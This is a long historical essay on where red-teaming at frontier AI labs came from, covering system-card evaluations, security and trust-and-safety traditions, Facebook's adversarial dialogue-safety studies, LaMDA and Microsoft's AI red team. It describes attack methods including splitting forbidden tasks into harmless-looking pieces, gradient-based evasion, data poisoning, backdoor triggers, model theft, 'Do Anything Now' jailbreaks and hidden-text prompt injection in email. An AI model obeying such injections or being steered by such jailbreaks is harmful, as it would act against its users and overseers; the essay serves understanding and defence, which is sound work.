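# Where red-teaming at frontier AI labs came from

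## What red-teaming is, and how its ancestry can be tested

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers learn of its weaknesses. Armies and computer-security teams did it for decades before AI companies adopted the term. Today the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) red-team their language models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany each model.

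Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a fair sample of red-teaming. Anthropic uses crowdworkers, who are paid per task or per hour through online marketplaces, to attack its models and to choose the answers they prefer. Such choices are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks using a version without safeguards. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that only a few experts could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so the score depends a good deal on who is asking. When such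 specialists come from outside the lab, the exercise is called external expert red-teaming. It is also a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could enable large-scale harm, regardless of what it does by default.

Anthropic also used automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another. The attacker, a language model without safeguards, played the role of a human red-teamer and had 400 calls to get Fable 5.1 to help with tasks such as ransomware. Whenever a safeguard blocked it, it could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Outside firms tested the model too. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attack code out of it, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets past the safeguards on task after task. Its testers reported 11 possible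 breaks. In ten of these, they had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked harmless. Four of the ten produced a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the dangerous parts.

The card alone can't establish where this habit came from, because it contains evidence for every theory. The biology tests reflect a fear of mass death. Contracts with outside attackers are common in computer security. Anthropic also reports on child safety, election integrity and social bias, which are the concerns of quite different professions.

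### Penetration tests and benchmarks

Security professionals distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society. A penetration tester systematically looks for ways into a given target, such as a payment server, and measures the risk that each one poses. A red team tests the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. It might find that the server is secure but that the help desk will reset a password for anyone who sounds upset. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one security practitioner told Singh and colleagues, but to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment.

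By that standard, much of what AI labs call red-teaming doesn't qualify. CSET, a technology-policy think tank at Georgetown University, notes that some experts liken writing hostile prompts to stress-testing software, and many security people dislike the labs' borrowing of the term. The labs use it in the looser sense, for almost any determined attempt to make a model misbehave.

Even in the loose sense, red-teaming differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of test. For the fixed test, OpenAI collected hostile prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and counted how often each model refused. The earlier models did worse, as one would expect. For the other test, attackers could read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI scored the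 worst case, counting the model as passing only if it withstood all *n* attempts.

That is much stricter than an average. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would withstand a hundred attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A real attacker learns from each failure, so the model's actual chance is probably lower.

The two kinds of test become less distinct over time, because attacks that have already succeeded make a decent benchmark for later models. Labs also use attacks for adversarial training, in which a model trains on the inputs that made it fail so that it fails less often.

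### Red teams before AI

The oldest proposed ancestor of red-teaming is the devil's advocate, the Roman Catholic official who had to argue against a candidate for sainthood. The use of red for the opponent came later. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union.

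Aerospace engineers used "tiger teams" to assess the reliability of vehicles. Singh and colleagues cite a 1964 paper for these teams, while Majumdar and colleagues introduce the term in connection with computer security in the 1990s. Both may well be right, since names in this area spread from one field to another.

The US National Security Agency had red teams in the 1980s that imitated attackers to assess classified systems. After September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, the CIA created its Red Cell, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own plans. By the 2000s, "red-teaming" therefore covered two different activities, attacking systems and challenging ideas. AI labs have mostly adopted the practice of attacking systems. From here on, "the security tradition" means the military and computer-security practice of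 imitating an attacker to test defences.

Many of the people who did this work on computers had started out breaking in without permission. Singh and colleagues recount this history. In the 1980s the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals. In the 1990s some hackers worked openly with companies, while others published flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to press companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of a hacker group, L0pht, to testify on computer security, and over time many hackers took jobs as professional red-teamers. Software companies had also begun releasing products faster and with less testing, which left outsiders to find the flaws. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were running bug bounties, which offer money to anyone who reports a flaw.

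AI has a contest that closely resembles the bounty. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for people who find ways to jailbreak the leading companies' models. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker partly on techniques from its contests, and ran that attacker against Fable 5.1 for Anthropic.

Social media companies had a different problem that no penetration test would find. When a crowd organises to harass someone on a platform, nobody breaks in, and the software works as designed. From the mid-2000s the big sites depended on what their users posted, and in the 2010s the volume grew beyond what companies could or would check as it arrived. They asked users to flag bad posts under set headings such as hate speech or harassment, built automatic filters, and, to keep costs down, outsourced much of the round-the-clock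 checking to crowdworkers, mostly outside the rich countries.

The profession of trust and safety grew up around all this. Its staff write and enforce the rules on abuse and harmful content at online platforms. Their tools had well-known defects. A complaint filed under a heading like "harassment" loses its context, and organised groups could flag posts to get them taken down. But a lab needs a written policy on what counts as hate speech before it can test a chatbot for it, and trust and safety staff had spent years drafting such policies and arguing over the edge cases.

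Chatbots changed the job because platforms had judged what other people wrote, and now the company's own product was doing the writing. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "It is no longer just user-generated content." Singh and colleagues expected companies to be held to a higher standard for text that seems to be in their own voice.

### Who might have brought it to the labs

People who argue about how red-teaming reached AI usually have three groups in mind. The first is existential-safety researchers, who work on AI because they think it could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Many of them do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. They also worry about misuse, especially engineered pandemics, but unlike the other two groups, they treat the model itself as an adversary. A capable system might behave well on nearly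 every input and disastrously on a few, so someone has to search for those few.

In both the security tradition and trust and safety, the adversary is a person. Security engineers picture an intruder who wants data or control of a machine, while trust-and-safety teams picture a harasser or a propagandist with a thousand fake accounts. The two professions often count as one candidate ancestor because both defend a product against people who abuse it, but their training has little in common, and it will sometimes matter which one a case involves.

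AI ethics research studies bias, discrimination, toxicity and other social harms of AI systems in use. These harms often involve no adversary. Someone asks an ordinary question and gets a stereotype back, and if anyone is to blame, it is the company that released the system. Red-teaming is built on imitating attackers, so it fits these cases awkwardly. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," a responsible-AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues. But the US government's 2023 definition of AI red-teaming explicitly includes discriminatory outputs, so red-teaming must have some use here.

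The usual list leaves out adversarial testing in NLP (natural-language processing), in which people or programs write inputs meant to make a language model fail. A well-known example is Robin Jia and Percy Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They tested models that answered questions about passages of text. When they added a distracting sentence that would not mislead a human reader, the average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers doing this kind of work use an imagined adversary to avoid crediting a model with understanding when it has only learned shortcuts.

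This fourth candidate matters because it included much of the red-teaming method early. By 2019, researchers at Facebook were paying crowdworkers to write inputs that would make a model fail, then training on the failures. If we omit this work, we have to find another origin for the same features, and we start to mistake the use of crowdworkers in labs' studies for a sign that red-teaming came from content moderation.

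Singh and colleagues' genealogy has roughly this problem. They trace red-teaming of generative AI to two sources: hackers who turned professional, and platforms that enlisted their users in moderation. Microsoft's 2018 AI red team then extended the security work to offensive and false content. In 2022, they say, the major developers turned to established security tactics: they contracted hackers and outside experts, gave moderation work to crowdworkers, and used automated filters. They mention no adversarial testing in NLP before that year. Their introduction mentions existential risk as part of the public mood of 2023, but they don't treat it as a source of methods.

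Some of this follows from their subject, which is how ordinary people came to take part in testing, or *public* red-teaming. Hackers and flagged posts should come first in that account. They are also open about their shared focus on preventing "sociotechnical" harms, which arise from how people and technology interact. Their examples include stereotyping, toxic language and misleading information. Their evidence is 26 interviews, observation at three public events and a literature survey. The practitioners they quote on the history spoke in autumn 2023, well after the labs had adopted red-teaming.

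CSET, Majumdar and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all say that the term "red-teaming" came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, and there is little reason to doubt it. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the two longer histories both have authors from one nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The origin of the method is less clear. Platforms used crowdworkers before labs did, but this resemblance doesn't show that labs got the method from platforms, since NLP researchers had used crowdworkers too.

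### Five tests of descent

To get beyond resemblance, one can put the same five questions to each early case of red-teaming at an AI company.

- Whom does the work credit? A citation is good evidence that the authors knew of an earlier practice. It is weaker evidence that they learned from it, because authors also add references late, to please a reviewer or to place their work in a field.
- Who did it, and where had they worked before? Know-how moves with people, so a former penetration tester on the team counts for a lot. One person can belong to two traditions, however, and job titles hide this.
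- What was the method? Here the odd details are worth more than the general idea. Anyone might think of trying to break a chatbot. If two groups give their testers nearly the same instructions and the same rating scale, coincidence becomes hard to believe.
- Which harms did the testers look for? A team that hunts for slurs has probably been listening to different people from a team that hunts for nerve-agent recipes.
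- What did the authors say it was for? They may have wanted a safer product, a better classifier, or practice for the day when models become truly dangerous. Stated purposes are cheap, and whoever paid for the work may have had another one.

The answers can easily point to different origins. Suppose a bank starts holding "fire drills" at its call centre. Actors ring up with invented emergencies and try to talk the staff into moving a stranger's money. The name comes from fire safety, and the bank's handbook quotes a fire-brigade manual. The method and the two people who run the drills come from mystery shopping, in which a shop pays someone to pose as a customer. An insurer funds the drills to reduce fraud claims. The scripts follow real cases that a pensioners' charity collected.

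A historian who reads only the handbook will credit the fire brigade, while one who traces the funding will credit the insurer. The charity also has a fair claim. Method and people probably deserve the most weight here, because nobody at the bank would have known how to run a drill without the mystery shoppers, whereas almost any name would have worked. But the charity better explains why the drills concern pensioners' savings rather than, for example, rude service.

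All of that concerns descent, meaning who passed the practice on. Whether the bank would have ended up with something similar anyway is a question of counterfactual need, which requires different evidence. Fraud losses were mounting, so another bank or a regulator might have come up with the drills within a year or two. In that case, the mystery shoppers were still the source of the bank's drills, but the bank would have ended up with similar ones without them.

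AI labs may also have started red-teaming because they needed it, rather than because they inherited it from an earlier group. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has an obvious motive to find the embarrassing answers before a journalist does, even if nobody there worries about extinction or knows any military history. Citations and staff lists can help show whether the practice passed from one group to another. The most useful evidence of need is parallel invention. If labs with few people or references in common arrived at the same practice at about the same time, the pressure to adopt it was probably general and no single group was essential. Even so, the first group to adopt it may have decided how early the testing began and which harms it looked for.

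## Facebook's dialogue-safety studies, 2019–2020

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn the casual speech of 18-to-24-year-olds by talking to them. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist tweets and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft had switched it off, the BBC reported in *Tay*. Some of the attacks took no skill, because Tay would repeat what users had written if they asked it to. Tay generated other offensive replies itself, according to The Hacker News in *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), which reported that Microsoft deleted up to 96,000 tweets.

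Microsoft had tested Tay before the launch. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* mentions stress tests, filters and user studies. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He also blamed a coordinated group that had "exploited a vulnerability". Security engineers use this language for break-ins, but a trust-and-safety team would probably have recognised the incident as an ordinary pile-on.

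Tay became the standard example of why chatbot makers should expect hostile users. Facebook researchers cited it in both studies described here, through a 2017 commentary titled *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*.

### A contest for secure programs

Facebook's method began as a programming contest at the University of Maryland. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) complained that security contests rewarded people for breaking software, while programming contests ignored security. They wanted to find out who could build a secure program, and in 2015 they ran three contests with 116 teams.

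Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Builders wrote a program to a given specification, such as a cash machine and the bank computer it talks to. Breakers then read the builders' code and submitted test cases that exposed defects, and a security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. One breaker noticed that a cash machine's encrypted messages hardly changed from one transaction to the next, and altered the sum withdrawn by flipping bits in a message. In the last phase, the builders repaired their programs and could win points back by showing that several test cases exposed the same fault.

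The scoring encouraged breakers to look for flaws that others would miss. They could submit only a few tests against each program, and teams that found the same flaw had to share the points. The funding came from the security field, including the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Lockheed Martin and several security firms.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to language processing. Three of the four organisers worked at Maryland too, which may be how they came across it. They objected that researchers tested language systems on text much like their training text, so a system could ignore anything rare, such as negation, and still score well.

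Ettinger and colleagues dropped the fixing phase. In their version, builders submitted systems for tasks such as judging whether a film review was favourable. Breakers looked at some of the systems' output and wrote minimal pairs, which are two sentences with one small difference. "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" are both favourable, but a crude system might label the second unfavourable because of the word "mad". A pair counted as a break only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, because the breakers could then identify what had caused the failure.

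Nothing in this contest was offensive or dangerous. One team attacked by using neither/nor constructions and changing prepositions. The organisers mostly wanted to learn what the systems understood, though they remarked that users would attack any released system because they "want to break it for fun".

Some of the participants later became well known for research on AI ethics, so that field and adversarial testing in NLP shared people from early on. Emily Bender, one of the organisers, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a prominent critique of large language models. Hal Daumé III, another organiser, and Su Lin Blodgett, one of the breakers, co-wrote a critical survey of research on bias in language processing in 2020.

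### Breaking a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, credit both contests. Three of the four authors worked at Facebook AI Research, the company's research laboratory. Their target was a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and offensive. They replaced the teams of experts with crowdworkers, brought back the fixing phase, and ran the whole thing as a loop:

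1. Build. They trained a first classifier on roughly 150,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit, had compiled these comments to help identify personal attacks.
2. Break. They asked crowdworkers to "beat the system" by writing a message that the worker found offensive and the classifier marked safe. A worker could earn five points, with two tries for each, and saw the classifier's verdict every time. Half the time the worker also got a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.
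3. Fix. Once they had 1,000 messages that had beaten the classifier, they trained a new one on these and the Wikipedia comments.
4. Repeat. They sent the crowdworkers back to attack the new classifier. From then on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

They did this for three rounds and collected 3,000 messages. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds, workers had to beat both the original classifier and a retrained one. Fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer classifier and were then stopped by the original, so the retraining must account for nearly all of the drop.

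The attacks also became less profane. About 18% of messages contained profanity when Dinan and colleagues asked workers for offensive messages without a classifier to beat, but only about 1% did by the third adversarial round. Workers used figures of speech ("snakes hiding in the grass") or relied on knowledge the classifier lacked, such as the fact that many cultures find the idea of eating cats offensive. They also discovered that using the word "not" could make the classifier mislabel messages.

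The messages collected without a classifier served as a control. Any 3,000 extra examples might have improved the classifier, so Dinan and colleagues trained a rival on three rounds of 1,000 ordinary offensive messages. To compare the two they used a score called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall *R* (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

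F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On the first round of ordinary messages, for example, the original classifier had a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 59.0%, which gives an F1 of 67.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy would be misleading here because the test sets contained nine safe messages for every offensive one. A classifier that labeled every message safe would be 90% accurate, but its F1 would be zero because it would catch no offensive messages.

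| Test messages | Original classifier (F1) | After three ordinary rounds (F1) | After three adversarial rounds (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score of zero on the adversarial set doesn't measure how good it was. An offensive message got into the set only if that classifier had already marked it safe, so its recall and F1 there had to be zero. A much better classifier in its place would also have scored zero.

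On adversarial messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. Some of that roughly 26-point gap arose because each classifier did best on the kind of message it had trained on. But on ordinary messages, the adversarially trained classifier was only about 4 points behind.

Dinan and colleagues then asked workers to add an offensive reply to an existing conversation. The context could make a harmless sentence offensive, as when "Yes, you should definitely do it!" answers "Should I hurt myself?" Workers averaged 2.89 points against the best classifier on this task, up from 1.6 without the conversation. Training the classifier on 3,000 of these replies helped, especially when it could read the earlier conversation (an F1 of 66.4, against 59.0 when it couldn't).

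### Attacking the chatbot itself

In the 2019 work, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages, and the classifier failed if it let them through. Dinan and colleagues suggested that future work could have people try to make a chatbot misbehave. Two of them, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, did this in 2020 with Xu, Ju and others at Facebook. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, they asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while goading it into saying something unsafe.

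Each conversation ran for 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. After each reply from the bot, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed how many people would object to it (almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half). Three other workers then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances. The workers marked about 40% of the utterances as offensive, and a third of those, roughly 10,000, came from the bots. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic used BAD in 2022.

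Xu and colleagues also learned how to run such an exercise more effectively. Most workers started by swearing at the bot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already caught swearing. The researchers then suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics. The workers' own messages became less offensive, and the bots gave unsafe replies more often. Workers did better late in a conversation, once they had found the bot's weak spots, and the more successful workers tended to return. Xu and colleagues therefore recommended long conversations and repeat workers.

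The researchers used the data to train a new classifier, which scored an F1 of 80.8 on BAD's test conversations, compared with 61.5 for the best earlier classifier. They then used it to screen both the user's messages and the replies of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. Whenever the classifier flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. In one test, the user said that old people were gross. Without the classifier, BlenderBot agreed, but with it, the bot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

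On 180 hostile test conversations, human judges found 55% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable. Adding the 2019 classifier as a screen raised the share to 78.2%, and using the new classifier instead raised it to 94.4%. Screening didn't make the bot noticeably duller. Raters asked which bot they would rather talk to for a long time showed no significant preference, and the screened bot changed the subject only 0.3% of the time in friendly conversation.

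The 94.4% figure probably overstates the screened bot's safety, because the test conversations came from attacks on six other versions of the bot, and nobody had a chance to adapt their attacks to the new screen. Xu and colleagues concede that hostile users could still trick their systems. When one user asked the screened bot for its least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. Their safest version, which also avoided subjects such as politics and religion, reached 96.6%, and they wondered whether a failure rate of 3.4% was good enough for release.

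### Google's LaMDA

Google was doing much the same by January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a family of chatbot models and how Google collected conversations to make them safer. Participants held some ordinary conversations, some on sensitive topics and some with "adversarial intent". The instructions for the adversarial conversations told them to look, at every exchange, for a statement or question that would provoke an unsafe response, and to be "as creatively provocative as possible". Participants could stop after five exchanges if they had got an unsafe reply by then. If they still had none after ten, they gave up and started again.

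Other crowdworkers then judged about 48,000 of the model's utterances and found about 6,500 unsafe. Google used these labels to train LaMDA to score its candidate replies and discard the risky ones. Google held back a set of the adversarial conversations for the final safety test. Making the model bigger without this training did little to improve safety.

It isn't entirely clear who the attackers were. Thoppilan and colleagues describe them as "expert analysts" in one place, as crowdworkers in another, and elsewhere as a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers. They sent their demographic survey to 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, so Google seems to have relied heavily on its own people, whereas Facebook had hired people from outside the company.

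It is debatable how much Google's adversarial testing derived from Facebook's. Thoppilan and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, but for the separate safety filter. When they discuss adversarial testing, they point to Google's own bug bounty and to Dynabench, a platform on which people write inputs to fool language models. Google staff therefore knew of the Facebook work, but they could also learn from an in-house security programme, and the idea was already circulating by 2022.

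### Whose practice was it?

None of the three chatbot papers uses the term "red-teaming" for its testing, so a search for the word's origin would miss them. Dinan and colleagues write of "breaking" a model and of "adversarial attack", Xu and colleagues of "bot-adversarial dialogue", and Thoppilan and colleagues of "adversarial testing". The 2020 study and the LaMDA work still meet the definition of red-teaming used here, and the 2019 study does too if a moderation classifier counts as the system under attack.

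Dinan and colleagues credit secure programming for the name and three phases of their method. They probably took more than the name, because they restored the fixing phase that the NLP contest lacked. But adversarial training was already popular in machine learning, so the idea of a "fix" didn't have to come from security. They also cite Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension attacks and an earlier game in which crowdworkers competed to supply the most useful training data.

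This work can reasonably be seen as trust and safety. The 2019 paper opens with trolls and "bad actors" who work hard to avoid detection. The training data came from an effort to police personal attacks on Wikipedia, and the instructions to workers imitated a public forum. Dinan and colleagues also cite researchers who had fooled Google's tool for detecting toxic comments. A better classifier of this kind is a moderation tool, and Facebook had more content to moderate than almost any other company.

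Professional moderators work from written rules, whereas Dinan and colleagues deliberately let workers judge what was "offensive" by their own sense of what one says to a stranger. Xu and colleagues note that many deployed systems use information about the user to help detect abuse, but their own study leaves such information out. Google came closer to professional practice with LaMDA, giving its testers a long list of forbidden content, from slurs and self-harm to investment advice and claims about election integrity.

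The case for AI ethics as a source of red-teaming rests on the harms these studies addressed, and it gets stronger in 2020. Hate speech against particular groups was one of the main kinds of offensive language that workers used on the bots. Xu and colleagues reviewed research on bias and fairness and tried to reduce gender bias in BlenderBot. They worried that using only US annotators and following the majority's judgment would miss what offends minorities. Dinan was also first author on a 2019 study of gender bias in dialogue.

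But the adversarial test barely detected bias. When Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot to use fewer gendered words, its use of them fell by roughly half, but its score on the hostile conversations rose only from 55.0% to 55.6%. They admitted that this was arguably the wrong test for the purpose. A method from AI ethics research would presumably have been better at detecting bias.

Of the possible sources, adversarial testing in NLP has the best claim to both the method and the people. The researchers worked on dialogue at a research laboratory and used the field's usual tools of crowdworkers, held-out test sets and F1 scores. Dinan and Weston also co-wrote *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which people wrote inputs to fool a model in repeated rounds. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Much the same people used much the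 same method whether or not there was a safety problem, which is hard to explain if the method came from content moderation or ethics.

By these tests, the loop's name and outline came from security, through language researchers who adapted them, while its choice of harms and stated purpose came mostly from trust and safety. Tay gave any company with a chatbot a reason to try something similar.

Existential-safety researchers hardly appear in this work. Neither Facebook paper discusses extinction or loss of control. Thoppilan and colleagues say their safety work can be understood "as a process for AI value alignment", but they took their safety goals from Google's AI Principles, a corporate policy. They come closest to the alignment researchers' worry when they discuss problems with their testing. Most testers found the common failures but missed rare ones, some of which the team feared could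 be severe.

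## Microsoft's AI red team and the security tradition

In 2018, Microsoft formed a team of security specialists to attack AI systems. The team was already doing this when language researchers at Facebook were paying crowdworkers to test a classifier with insults. If the AI labs took more than the term "red-teaming" from the security tradition, this team is one of the more likely routes.

The specialists worked in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning algorithms and defences against them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, says in the 2025 SC Media column *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that academics had been warning since 2002 that AI systems were insecure. Most of the systems they had in mind sorted or scored things and couldn't hold a conversation.

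### Attacks on models that don't talk

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input. A spammer who pads an advert with paragraphs from a novel, so that the filter takes it for a letter, is evading a classifier. Images allow a more mathematical version. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a report from Google, imagine a website that displays a user's photo if its model recognises a celebrity. The attacker gets in by adding faint noise to a photo of himself, using the "fast gradient sign method":

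x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here *x* is the original image, *L* is the model's error on it, and ε is a small number, the most any pixel may change. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. These tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. If a simple model multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight and adds up the results, the attack shifts the total by ε*nm*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. With 100,000 pixels, ε can be too small for a person to notice and still change the model's answer.

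Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Suppose a mail company retrains its spam filter on its users' reports. A gang could open thousands of accounts, send itself spam and mark it as legitimate, and the next filter would let that spam through. Tay, which learned from strangers' messages, was vulnerable to much the same attack. In a related attack, someone plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. In one of Fabian and Crisp's examples, a student secretly gives an essay-marking model extra training so that it awards the top grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".

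An attacker may steal a model by copying its file, but an outsider can also send the model thousands of inputs, record its answers and train a copy on them. Brunner, Fabian and colleagues point out in *AI red teaming tradecraft*, slides from a 2023 talk by Google and DeepMind staff, that this saves the thief the cost of gathering training data. The copy also helps with evasion, because attacks that fool one model often fool another. The attacker can test attacks on the copy and use the ones that work against the original.

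In all of these attacks, the attacker has a goal, and the defender can usually tell whether the attacker achieved it, for example whether the spam arrived. Facebook's researchers could not tell as easily whether an attack had worked, since they needed several people to judge whether a chatbot's reply was offensive.

### Microsoft's team, from 2018

Sources differ slightly on when the team began, but 2018 is the better date. Microsoft's own accounts and Siva Kumar's column both give that year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the team, says the team grew out of earlier red-team work at the company and became official in 2018. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says Siva Kumar launched it in 2019.

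According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team at first looked for ordinary security flaws and tried evasion attacks on older kinds of models. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hackers who work for hostile states. The field was so small that people joked everyone in it could fit in a 14-foot catamaran.

The team also tried to help other security staff understand attacks on AI. In October 2020 Microsoft released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix with academic and industry partners and MITRE, an American government research non-profit. MITRE already maintained ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods real intruders use, arranged by the stage of the break-in. The new matrix did the same for attacks on machine learning, and MITRE later developed it into ATLAS. A security analyst who had never trained a model could look up poisoning or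 model theft and see where it fitted into a longer attack. Microsoft also published Counterfit, a program that automates such attacks.

The team took on offensive and false content by two routes, one of which was a merger. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024), an article for Microsoft's news site, describes a separate group led by Forough Poursabzi, who worked on AI ethics at the company. Her group studied whether generative AI could cause harm, either because someone intended it or because of flaws its makers had overlooked. The two groups merged and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national-security specialist.

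The other route was GPT-4, which Siva Kumar's team received from OpenAI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," he told CSO Online. Attacks that had worked on earlier systems failed on this one, and the team's list of possible failures no longer fit the system. He writes in the SC Media column that the team had to start over, including on the question of who the attacker was.

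Fairness had entered the work somewhat earlier. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (June 2022) appeared five months before ChatGPT. It mentions projects lasting six weeks to three months at the two companies, and recommendations such as more representative training data or a focus group to look for unfairness. These remedies come from AI ethics research, and a penetration tester would have had little reason to propose them.

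Microsoft wrote in August 2023 that dozens of security and responsible-AI staff had spent hundreds of hours attacking its Bing chatbot before its release earlier that year. ("Responsible AI" is the usual corporate name for work on fairness, harmful content and similar problems.) The company had also tested the underlying GPT-4 model before building the chatbot, and it credits that work to the responsible-AI experts alone. Testing a general-purpose model before building a product on it is the closest thing in Microsoft's history to what the labs do, so Microsoft's account makes it harder to trace the labs' practice to its security engineers.

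### What the team learned from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from red-teaming more than 100 products, and several would be familiar to a penetration tester. They advise starting with what a system can do and where people will use it, since a mistake matters more in a program that summarises patients' records than in one that helps with short stories. They also found that attackers rarely need mathematical evasion techniques, because a well-chosen prompt or an image with instructions written across it is often enough.

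Siva Kumar offers some evidence for this. His team searched Reddit, 4chan, Discord and other places where people trade jailbreaks, and found them sharing prompts such as "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character without rules. The team found none of the computed strings of odd characters that researchers had shown could get past a model's safeguards when added to the end of a request. He also reports that larger models were easier to jailbreak, because their training had made them better at following instructions.

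Traditional security flaws remained common. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component would have let an attacker make Microsoft's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Language models add a new flaw, prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source. Fabian and Crisp describe a phishing email with a paragraph in white letters on a white background. The recipient can't see the paragraph, but a model screening the email reads its instruction to classify the message as legitimate.

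The remaining lessons deal with work for which security offers less guidance. Benchmarks can't replace red-teaming, because they measure harms that somebody has already defined. Automated tools such as PyRIT, which the team released in 2024, help testers test more cases, but people still have to judge whether a reply is biased or disturbing. Two of the team's exercises involved no attempt to break in. In one, testers asked an image generator for scenes with a boss and a secretary, without specifying anyone's sex, to see which sex it gave each role. In the other, they played users in distress to see how a chatbot would answer.

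The team's last lesson is that securing an AI system is never finished, so a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. This makes sense for theft, but it works less well for the example of the boss and the secretary, where there is no attacker whose costs Microsoft could raise.

By June 2026 the team included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in biological weapons, according to CSO Online. As well as hostile states, it now imitates what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". Microsoft still keeps a separate red team for conventional cybersecurity, though the two teams work together more as AI agents gain access to files and payment systems. In July 2026 the company announced gifts to 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* lists "alignment failures" among the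 problems red-teaming increasingly covers.

### Google's red team and its neighbours

When Google described its AI red team in July 2023, it had already had a conventional red team for more than a decade. Google said the AI team drew on insights from Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group, which both track real hackers, from DeepMind's research on attacks, and from "content abuse red teaming in Trust & Safety". So Google's trust-and-safety staff already did something the company called red-teaming, and the security team was learning from them.

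How much it learned is hard to say. Fabian and Crisp's report, published with the announcement, has nearly the same sentence about sources but omits trust and safety. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, list all four sources again. The omission may only be a matter of drafting. Still, most of the attacks in Fabian and Crisp's report come from adversarial machine learning, such as backdoors, poisoning and model theft, with prompt attacks added.

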